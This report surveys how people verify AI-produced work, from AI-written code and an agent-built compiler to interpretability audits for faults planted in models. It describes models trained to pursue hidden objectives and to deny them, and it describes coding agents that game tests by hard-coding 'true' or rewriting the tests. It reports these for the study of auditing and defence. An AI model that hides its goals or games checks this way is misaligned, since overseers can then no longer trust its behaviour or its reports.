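| ST5 antenna | Exact | Accurate | Directions and two frequencies |
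| Radio chip structures | Exact | Accurate but slow | Pairs of connections and a range of frequencies |
| PrefixRL adders | Exact | Digital logic | 2¹²⁸ input pairs, which a proof can cover |
| Generated processor | Examples, with a formal standard available | Digital logic | Far too many inputs and states to test |

A search will usually satisfy the specification it is given and nothing more. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two 3-bit numbers, which has only 64 possible input pairs. When they scored candidates on only some of the pairs, they never obtained a circuit that worked for all of them, even when they chose a new random selection in each generation. Testing all 64 pairs would reveal the failures, but tests of a large multiplier might never reach them. They had more success with circuits for square roots when the missing cases affected only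 the last few digits, because an approximate answer was acceptable.

A simulator that is accurate for ordinary designs may also be wrong for the strange ones that a search finds. Gordon and Bentley describe how John Koza and colleagues evolved many analogue circuits in simulation but could not build them, partly because the simulator allowed extremely high currents. The simulated circuits had also operated only at 27°C. Conversely, circuits that Adrian Stoica and colleagues evolved on real transistors sometimes failed in simulation. They therefore scored some candidates in each generation on hardware and others in simulation, which favoured designs that didn't depend on an effect present in only one of the two settings.

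Thompson tried to make his tone circuit less sensitive by continuing the search on five chips at once, held at the limits of the temperatures and supply voltages he wanted to allow. In four out of five cases, he obtained circuits with some robustness. The tests covered only a sample of conditions, so they could not guarantee that the circuit would work on a sixth chip. For clocked logic, the manufacturer measures how fast the gates settle across the permitted temperatures and voltages, and publishes limits that apply to any design that follows the timing rules. An engineer can check an unfamiliar circuit against those limits without measuring every copy.

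## Can developers verify and repair code that AI wrote?

Code from a language model is easier to inspect than Thompson's circuit. It is written in an ordinary programming language, usually with sensible names and comments, and a developer can run any part of it. But a developer who asked a model for code may know much less about it than a developer who wrote it themselves. Several recent experiments measured this difference.

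### Finding errors by reading

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well people find errors in code they wrote, code they produced with a chat model, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. They worked with three small Java problems: removing the last line break from a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each person solved one problem alone and one with the chat model, and only read the description of the third. The problem assigned to each condition varied between participants, so an easy problem could not favour one condition.

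The solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. Participants believed the study was about code quality and speed, so they had no reason to memorise their code. The researchers then planted four errors in each of a participant's two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third problem. An error might be a plus changed to a minus or a number shifted by one. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code, without any tools.

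| | Own code | Code made with the model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked errors that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants were 20% faster with their own code than with the model's, and found 11% more of the errors. The evidence for this difference is not very strong, since chance alone would produce a gap in time per error at least this large about 4% of the time. The gap between the model's code and unseen code is much larger and clearer, so participants learned something from prompting the model and checking its answers. However, they had never tried to solve the problem that the unseen code solved, so part of the gap may come from knowing the problem better rather than knowing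 the code better.

Memory explains some of the advantage of writing code oneself. Participants said they found 59.3% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% of those in the model's code. They looked for the errors in the same session that they produced the code, so the advantage could be smaller for someone who returns to a program after a year.

Participants also produced solutions much faster with the chat model, taking 14 and a half minutes instead of almost 25, while looking for errors took them only 30 seconds longer. The more serious drawback was that they missed one in five errors in the model's code, compared with about one in nine in their own. People who pasted the problem description into their prompts and kept most of the model's lines took longest to find each error.

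These results come from very short programs and a small model, Qwen3-32B, which the researchers ran on their own computer with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Nobody used a coding agent. Oertel and colleagues think developers would correct a stronger model's code less often and so might learn less about it, but that the code might also be closer to what they expected and easier to follow.

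### Agents, existing programs and new libraries

Coding agents edit a developer's files directly, so the developer writes even less. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular piece changed.

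The agent users had finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. Students then had 20 minutes to extend their programs, for instance by adding a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help them. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the agent users starting with better code but understanding it less, two effects that roughly cancelled out. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first program, the agent users did worse. This adjusted comparison is less reliable than the randomized one, because using the agent affected the quality of the first program.

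Reviewing the agent's changes may have helped. Seven students who approved them file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for six who let the changes through automatically. But the students who reviewed changes also tended to know more about web programming beforehand, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

Professional developers more often change an existing program. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added two similar features to a sports web application of 3,818 lines, the first without help and the second with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the work in half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 52% on questions about the application without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that chance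 could easily explain. One student passed all 13 tests by copying Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

Everyone worked without Copilot first, so practice probably accounts for some of the improvement in speed. Practice should also have raised the second set of comprehension scores, but they did not rise. With only 15 students, the experiment can't rule out that Copilot moderately improved or reduced comprehension.

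Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who use AI still learn the skills they need to check its work. They asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. The developers who had used AI for the tasks averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the company behind the study. The AI users did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

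The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. Two people who had the assistant write code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. Four who repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors averaged 24% and were also the slowest. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so weaker programmers may have asked for more help.

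Access to AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant. Those participants scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a test they took without it. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

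### Cognitive debt

These experiments tested individuals over an hour or two, but most software belongs to a team that maintains it for years. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses "cognitive debt" to mean the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. She describes a student team on her entrepreneurship course that was building a product quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

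Storey distinguishes this from two other problems. Technical debt, an older term, means shortcuts in the code that make it harder to change. Intent debt means that nobody has recorded what the software is for, what constraints it must meet and why the team designed it as it did. It is essentially a gap in the specification, and with that gap, either a person or an AI agent can write a patch that passes the tests but is still wrong.

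According to Storey, no single developer has to understand a whole system, but the team needs enough shared understanding to change it safely. Developers who write code, even badly, form at least a partial idea of how it works, but they can accept a model's code without forming one. AI may even reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, while cognitive debt grows. One sign of cognitive debt is that changes have results the developer didn't expect. Another is that only one or two people can explain the system.

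Her remedies include code review and meetings in which developers explain code they did not write. She warns against relying on AI to write the explanations, because a team can then have complete documentation that nobody has absorbed. The Rostock experiment supports her claim that individuals learn more from writing code than from accepting it. Her claim about whole teams rests mostly on cases like that of her students. Nobody knows how quickly cognitive debt builds up or how much harm it does.

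### A compiler written by agents

Some developers have stopped trying to understand the code and put their effort into tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes how 16 AI agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three families of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

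Carlini left the agents to choose their own tasks and spent most of his effort on the tests and the surrounding tools. He writes that the checks had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test and work on it alone. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, which they treated as one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

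Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that builds the kernel correctly. His program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the program recompiled some of the new compiler's files with GCC to narrow down which ones caused the failure. Different agents could then work on different files at the same time.

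This is the technician's method of swapping circuit boards, with GCC supplying the working parts. It has the same weakness, since some pairs of files failed together although each worked alone, and the agents needed delta debugging to find those pairs. Swapping files gave an agent a small example that the new compiler got wrong, but the agent still had to find the mistake in the compiler's code.

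The project eventually stalled. New features and fixes often broke code that had worked, even after Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this. The agents could not write a working version of a part that Linux needs to start on ordinary PC processors. Their version produced more than 60 kilobytes of instructions where Linux allows 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that step. Even with all its optimisations switched on, the compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with none. These were the limits of one model, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones, so they may not be limits of the approach.

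People can still evaluate the result by reading it. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation". Carlini felt uneasy about the experiment. He used to look for security holes in companies' products, and he worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

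A compiler is also unusually well suited to this approach because its specification is public, large collections of tests already exist, and GCC can serve as a test oracle for almost any program. A company that writes a new product usually has no earlier version that does the same job correctly.

### A team that doesn't read its code

StrongDM, a company whose software controls access to computer systems, applies a similar approach to a commercial product. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026) says the rules of its AI team forbid people from writing or reviewing code. The team started in July 2025 with three members.

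Ordinary tests were not enough because the agents took shortcuts. For example, an agent could pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to match the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios that described what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often stored them apart from the code the agents worked on. The team used a language model to judge what share of the runs would have satisfied the user.

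The product has to work with outside services such as Slack and the login service Okta, so the team had agents build imitations of them. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these imitations and test failures that would be dangerous to test on the real services. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares the scenarios to an outside team of testers, which companies have long found expensive but very effective.

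The case for dropping code review is stronger if review is a weak check. In the Rostock experiment, people who had written a short program minutes earlier still missed about one planted error in nine. Many of the students in Balepur and colleagues' study approved all of an agent's changes with a single click. Requiring someone to approve every change may therefore achieve less than its supporters expect, and the time might be better spent on testing.

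One objection is that agents write both the product and the imitation services, while a language model judges the results. If an agent misreads Okta's documentation, the same mistake could appear in the product and the imitation, and every scenario would pass. Knight and Leveson found that even programs people wrote separately can share faults. StrongDM reduces this risk by requiring its imitations to work with public software that other developers use to connect to the real services.

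Scenarios also provide little evidence of how the software handles rare or hostile inputs. Passing them indicates a low failure rate only if real use resembles the scenarios and the judge detects every failure. An attacker will look for inputs that the scenarios leave out. Willison remarks that security software is the last thing he would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code. McCarthy's account gives no figures for defects or security holes, so outsiders can't tell how well the practice works.

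Legal responsibility is a separate problem. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work, which is not true here. The practice is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team has room to improve if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, or about $20,000 a month by Willison's calculation.

### Outages and debugging time

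Evidence from companies is less controlled than the experiments. In July and August 2026, the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering managers at large American and British companies that develop critical software. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) identifies the client as Undo, which sells debugging tools and benefits if companies believe that AI code is hard to debug.

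Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, gives the main results:

- 81% of the managers said their organisation had had an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.
- They estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.
- They said that 35% of AI-generated code went into use before the engineering team fully understood it.
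- 79% said that their release cycles were no faster than before AI.

These figures come from managers' answers, not from incident records or timesheets. A large company that uses a lot of AI code will probably have at least one incident linked to it in six months, and the survey doesn't show whether human-written code would have caused fewer. It is also unclear whether AI is the reason for the long debugging hours, since chip verification engineers reported something similar in 2022. The survey is reasonable evidence that managers see understanding and debugging as a problem, but weak evidence of how much of the problem AI causes.

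### When agents do the debugging

A developer who doesn't understand a program might be able to have a coding agent repair it. None of the four experiments on programmers tested this, because participants had no agent when they later had to find errors or extend their programs. The experiments therefore measure how well people manage when an agent is unavailable or has failed. Oertel and colleagues cite a smaller experiment, by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which developers who let AI steer their work did well only while they had access to the AI.

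The compiler is the best evidence that agents can take over repair. They fixed enough faults to get a large program working, and no person had to know how its code worked. Carlini still had to recognise why the agents were stuck on the kernel and think of using GCC. To do that, he needed to know how the kernel's files fit together (level 2) and what would count as a correct result. He did not need level 3 facts about the compiler, because the agents could find those themselves.

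The same project is also evidence against leaving everything to agents, since their repairs kept breaking other features. In the Undo survey, 93% of managers said that an AI hallucination, a confident but false statement by a model, had led to a wrong diagnosis of a fault. That could mean a single case at each company, and Undo sells a remedy. But some of Oertel and colleagues' participants described a similar problem in their own work. They would give the model an error message, receive new code that also failed, and repeat the process without understanding the fault any better. Experiments by Shi, Yang and Chen suggest that a person who knows the cause of a fault can still help an agent.

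A wrong diagnosis does less harm when developers can reproduce the failure. The compiler's agents could rebuild the kernel after each attempted fix and see whether it worked, so a wrong explanation did little harm beyond wasting some computing time. An outage may depend on a rare combination of traffic, timing and data that nobody can recreate. Developers then have no test that would expose a wrong explanation, so someone has to compare the agent's account with the code and the records of the failure, and a developer who has never read the code will have to learn it during the outage.

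## Does looking inside a neural network help to find hidden faults?

A developer who has never read a program can still open its code after a failure, but a neural network has only weights and activations to inspect. Interpretability, the study of what those numbers represent and compute, has produced many tools for reading them. The clearest test of these tools is to try them on an artefact that is already understood or has a deliberately planted fault.

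### Studying a processor as if it were a brain

The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording doubted that their field's methods could explain the brain, even with unlimited data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they tested the methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record every transistor while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

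"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first tests a simulated chip running three video games by disabling one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not all. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game needed and another did not, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

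Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The switching rates of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording display had a direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those of a brain, but they were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Compressing all the recordings into six signals revealed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but nobody could work out from them how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

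Many neuroscientists objected to the comparison. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called it "provocative, but misleading", because brains have spare circuits that take over from damaged ones, rewire themselves as they learn, and don't keep software separate from hardware. Others accused Jonas and Kording of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought they had said openly what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

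Jonas and Kording also point out that three games are a narrow test. They might have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. Someone who already understood binary numbers could also have looked for an adder. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly concludes that the researchers lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, and argues that people who study AI systems are repeating the mistake.

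Researchers can record everything in a neural network and repeat any experiment exactly, as they can with the chip, although nobody designed the network's parts, just as nobody designed the brain's. But Jonas and Kording wanted a level 4 account of how the whole processor works, while an auditor who suspects a hidden fault may need only one or two facts at level 3.

### How the main tools work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token by a list of thousands of activations. Single units are a poor guide to what these lists mean because most units respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A network can represent more concepts than it has units by using combinations of units, and researchers call this superposition.

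A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites a list of activations a as a sum:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training favours accurate sums in which nearly every f is zero. Suppose a network has two units and three features: cooking (1, 0), law (0, 1) and sport (1, 1). The activations (2, 2) could mean cooking and law together, or sport alone. The autoencoder will represent them as sport because that needs only one feature, and this will be wrong if the text is about food regulations.

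Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, often with a language model's help. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

The other tools in the recent experiments work differently:

- The logit lens uses the network's own last step, which turns the final layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. Researchers apply that step to an earlier layer to see which token the network would favour if it stopped there.
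- A steering vector is the difference between a network's activations on contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest answers. Researchers add the difference to the activations while the network answers another question, and see how the answer changes.
- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.
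- A natural-language autoencoder turns activations into a written description, from which a second network tries to reconstruct the original numbers.

At their best, these tools supply level 3 facts. But an oracle can write a fluent description that is wrong, and the oracle is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test of how well people can find a planted fault. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers to imitate human judgement. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that these mistakes were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited others that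 it had not been trained to exploit, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. They had to explain one of its odd habits and list others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included chatting with the model, writing the opening words of its answer for it, and examining sparse-autoencoder features. Their breakthrough was finding the small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

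The fastest team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched through the active features until one led to the revealing data. Anthropic's researchers later found that searching the training data with the same sentence, without looking inside the model, worked equally well.

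The features were more useful in another case, where the model put chocolate in an omelette. A search of the data for similar text found only more recipes, but the active features included some about reward models' mistakes. Switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is much better evidence than just finding a suspicious feature, which might be active but irrelevant, like the transistors that followed the screen's brightness.

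Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from an experiment with four teams and one model. The experiment doesn't establish that interpretability is valuable in real audits, where there may be no small set of documents that explains a fault.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A larger experiment replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit thousands of times without remembering the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. These included flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations on AI safety.

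Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either sample conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using one of two methods. The weaker method used only examples of answers that kept the secret, while the stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. This produced four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total. According to their summary of the work, the stronger method reduced the share of test questions that drew a confession to about 1% or 2%, from 51% in the models trained on documents.

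The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each investigation, it could submit up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them matched it. Allowing several guesses makes the task easier than a real audit, in which a false alarm may delay a product.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
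|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatically varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with automatically varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering is the only white-box tool in the table. The summary puts the rate for chat alone at about 37%.

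The three best tools are black-box methods, which work by taking the model out of the role in which it learned to hide its behaviour. For example, the researchers had trained one model to praise everything Anthropic researchers showed it and to treat everyone else normally. When the agent had this model write users' messages, some of the users it invented introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped to find this behaviour.

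White-box tools did best on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to particular laws. On these models, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with sparse-autoencoder features and 14 with an activation oracle. Sheshadri and colleagues report 88% for the oracle and 0% for chat alone in their summary. But with either of two black-box tools the agent succeeded in 15 runs, so even here it did not need access to the model's internals.

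On average, white-box tools made the agent's results slightly worse on models with the stronger training. The hardest models were those with the stronger training that had learned from conversations, and no tool of any kind improved the success rate on them by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One limitation of the white-box tools was that the autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle read activations from 50 general-purpose prompts. A behaviour that depends on an unusual situation may leave little trace in those activations. The Volkswagen researchers could read the defeat device's conditions in the firmware without driving the car, but activations show only what a network does with the text it is given. An auditor who reads activations still has to find an input that triggers the behaviour, much like an auditor who reads outputs.

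### Why agents missed the evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by asking another model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer several explanations.

Agents often neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, they never used it. When they could write the start of the model's answer, they often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The automatic versions were better mainly because they generated many varied prompts without relying on the agent's judgement.

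Some tools also distracted the agent. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Petri, an automated black-box auditor whose standard tests are mainly for sabotage, also distracted the agent. Agents that read its reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents that had only chat.

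In other cases the agent saw the right evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the tests. The agent saw that a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems was active, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem. Parnin and Orso had found that programmers, too, did not always recognise a faulty line when a tool ranked it near the top of a list.

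Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. A stronger agent may make better use of what white-box tools output, but it may also need them less, because it can ask better questions in an ordinary conversation.

### Predicting what would change a behaviour

The behaviours in AuditBench were planted, whereas *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on faults and oddities already present in models. Its system, CHIVE, gives a model the same prompt 30 times and looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. An agent then edits the prompt, runs the model again, and measures how much each edit changes the behaviour. In one example, Google's Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because of the names of a function's parameters.

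The researchers then tested whether another agent could predict these results. They showed the agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three tools had helped in earlier experiments with planted faults, but here agents with a tool predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agents, and after several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

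The tools were sometimes useful. In the coding example, the natural-language autoencoder's description included "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent see that the parameter names had misled the model. In other cases, the output lacked the relevant information or was misleading. It usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the conversation, but almost never indicated whether one had caused the other.

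Karvonen and colleagues give reasons why this may not carry over to harder cases. Most of the behaviours in their test were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Developers use these tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool the program that grades it, and the network may represent such behaviour more distinctly. Developers also often want to know what a model had represented about its situation, for example that it was concealing something, rather than what would have changed its behaviour. Finally, anyone who can run the model can answer the questions in the CHIVE test by trying the edit, but the tools are most useful when no such check is available.

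However, they add that claims about a model's beliefs often imply a prediction. If a developer reports that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it without that belief. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until an experiment confirms them. Their results are especially relevant to repair, because an engineer needs to know what causes a fault to remove it.

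### What planted faults can't show

Researchers plant a fault in a model because they need to know the right answer to score an audit. But the way they plant it can affect which tools appear to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined this with medical questions in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They trained versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model to have one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses.

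An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models. Three white-box tools (honesty steering, sparse-autoencoder features and a relative of the logit lens) all improved its results on the racial bias, but steering worsened its results on the age bias. Auditors without white-box tools did best on models that mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in their step-by-step reasoning. Looking inside a network is less necessary when its ordinary output already reveals the fault.

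The training method also mattered. Some methods made the models worse at medicine or ordinary conversation. Models with the racial bias tended to show more signs of it in their activations if they had kept more of their medical ability, while models with the sex bias tended to show fewer signs of it if they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, but they mean that a tool's success on one set of models that lost abilities in training is weak evidence that it would work on a model that kept them.

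Planted faults may also be easier to find than naturally occurring ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research by Julian Minder and others in which the kind of narrow training used to plant faults left traces in a network's activations that simple tools could read. A fault that emerges during months of training on varied material may be more diffuse. Auditors in these experiments also know there is a fault to find. Auditors of a real product don't, so they have to decide when to stop looking. None of the experiments measures how often an auditor would clear a faulty model or reject a sound one.

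### Should anyone rely on interpretability for verification?

Amodei argues that developers urgently need to see inside their models because behaviour is unreliable evidence of deception. He compares testing for deceit from outside to asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers may be informative but nobody should rely on them. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would very probably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, among other problems. In 2025 he bet strongly that the field would achieve this within five to ten years, but worried that AI might become dangerously powerful sooner. He gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

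Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view but no longer does. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he agrees that a deceptive system could imitate good behaviour and that its internal processes might be harder to fake. But he thinks people who make this argument hold outside tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Its tools make errors, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent, so an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. It's also unclear whether understanding 99% of a network would be enough, and by Amodei's figures, 30 million features may be 3% or less of the concepts in a model.

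Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences that are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The others include reading a model's written reasoning and asking many copies of a model the same question to look for inconsistencies. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to work that it could check on practical tasks.

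One commenter on Nanda's essay noted that experiments may make black-box methods look too good, because companies put far more effort into refining a chatbot's outward behaviour than researchers put into a test model's. In a real product, the activations might therefore reveal more than the answers, even if the opposite is true in the laboratory. The experiments so far cannot rule this out.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against much of the work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its individual units and circuits. They argue that nobody can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to understand without losing the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also think the field has a poor record. For example, some methods for highlighting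 the important parts of an image gave almost the same result after researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. Potts disagrees about the record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), writing that the number of success stories is rising fast.

The compression argument is a strong objection to seeking a complete account of a large model (level 4), but a weaker one to searching for a single fact (level 3). Nobody had to summarise all of Volkswagen's firmware to find the variable that detected a test. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept looking inside a model, but prefer to study broad patterns of activity across many units, which researchers can strengthen or suppress. Steering vectors belong to this approach, and steering towards honesty did badly in AuditBench, so the experiments don't clearly favour it.

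*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues for giving auditors white-box access, and its case does not rest on interpretability alone. With the weights, auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to construct inputs that make the model fail. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability returns, since developers often suppress such abilities without removing them. AuditBench tested neither method, so its results are not evidence against them.

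The paper also explains how internal evidence could support a claim that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Conversations can only provide examples in which it does or doesn't. If no classifier the auditor tried could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model can't adjust its answers like this. Nanda's objection still applies, because a better classifier might succeed.

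Auditors who can look inside a model still need to test it from the outside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides direct evidence of how the actual system behaves and can be used with any type of model. In both Anthropic's auditing game and AuditBench, auditors who found a suspicious feature confirmed it by observing the model's behaviour.

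Developers may refuse deeper access because they fear leaks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or having them work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants. It also recommends giving auditors documents and training data, which the three successful teams in Anthropic's game had and the unsuccessful team did not.

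## What can be proved about a neural network?

An auditor who finds no fault in a neural network may have overlooked one. A proof could rule out a particular fault for every input in a given range. Engineers can attempt such proofs because a network, like a digital circuit, is made up of operations with exact mathematical definitions.

### Bounds and case splitting

Consider a network with one input, x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two units. Relu is the standard name for replacing a negative number with zero, as a typical unit does. The network's output is

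relu(x) + relu(−x).

Bound propagation starts with the range of the input and works out a range for each unit, layer by layer. Here each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. That bound is correct, but the two units are never active together, because x and −x can't both be positive. This level 3 fact about the network's internals lowers the bound to 1.

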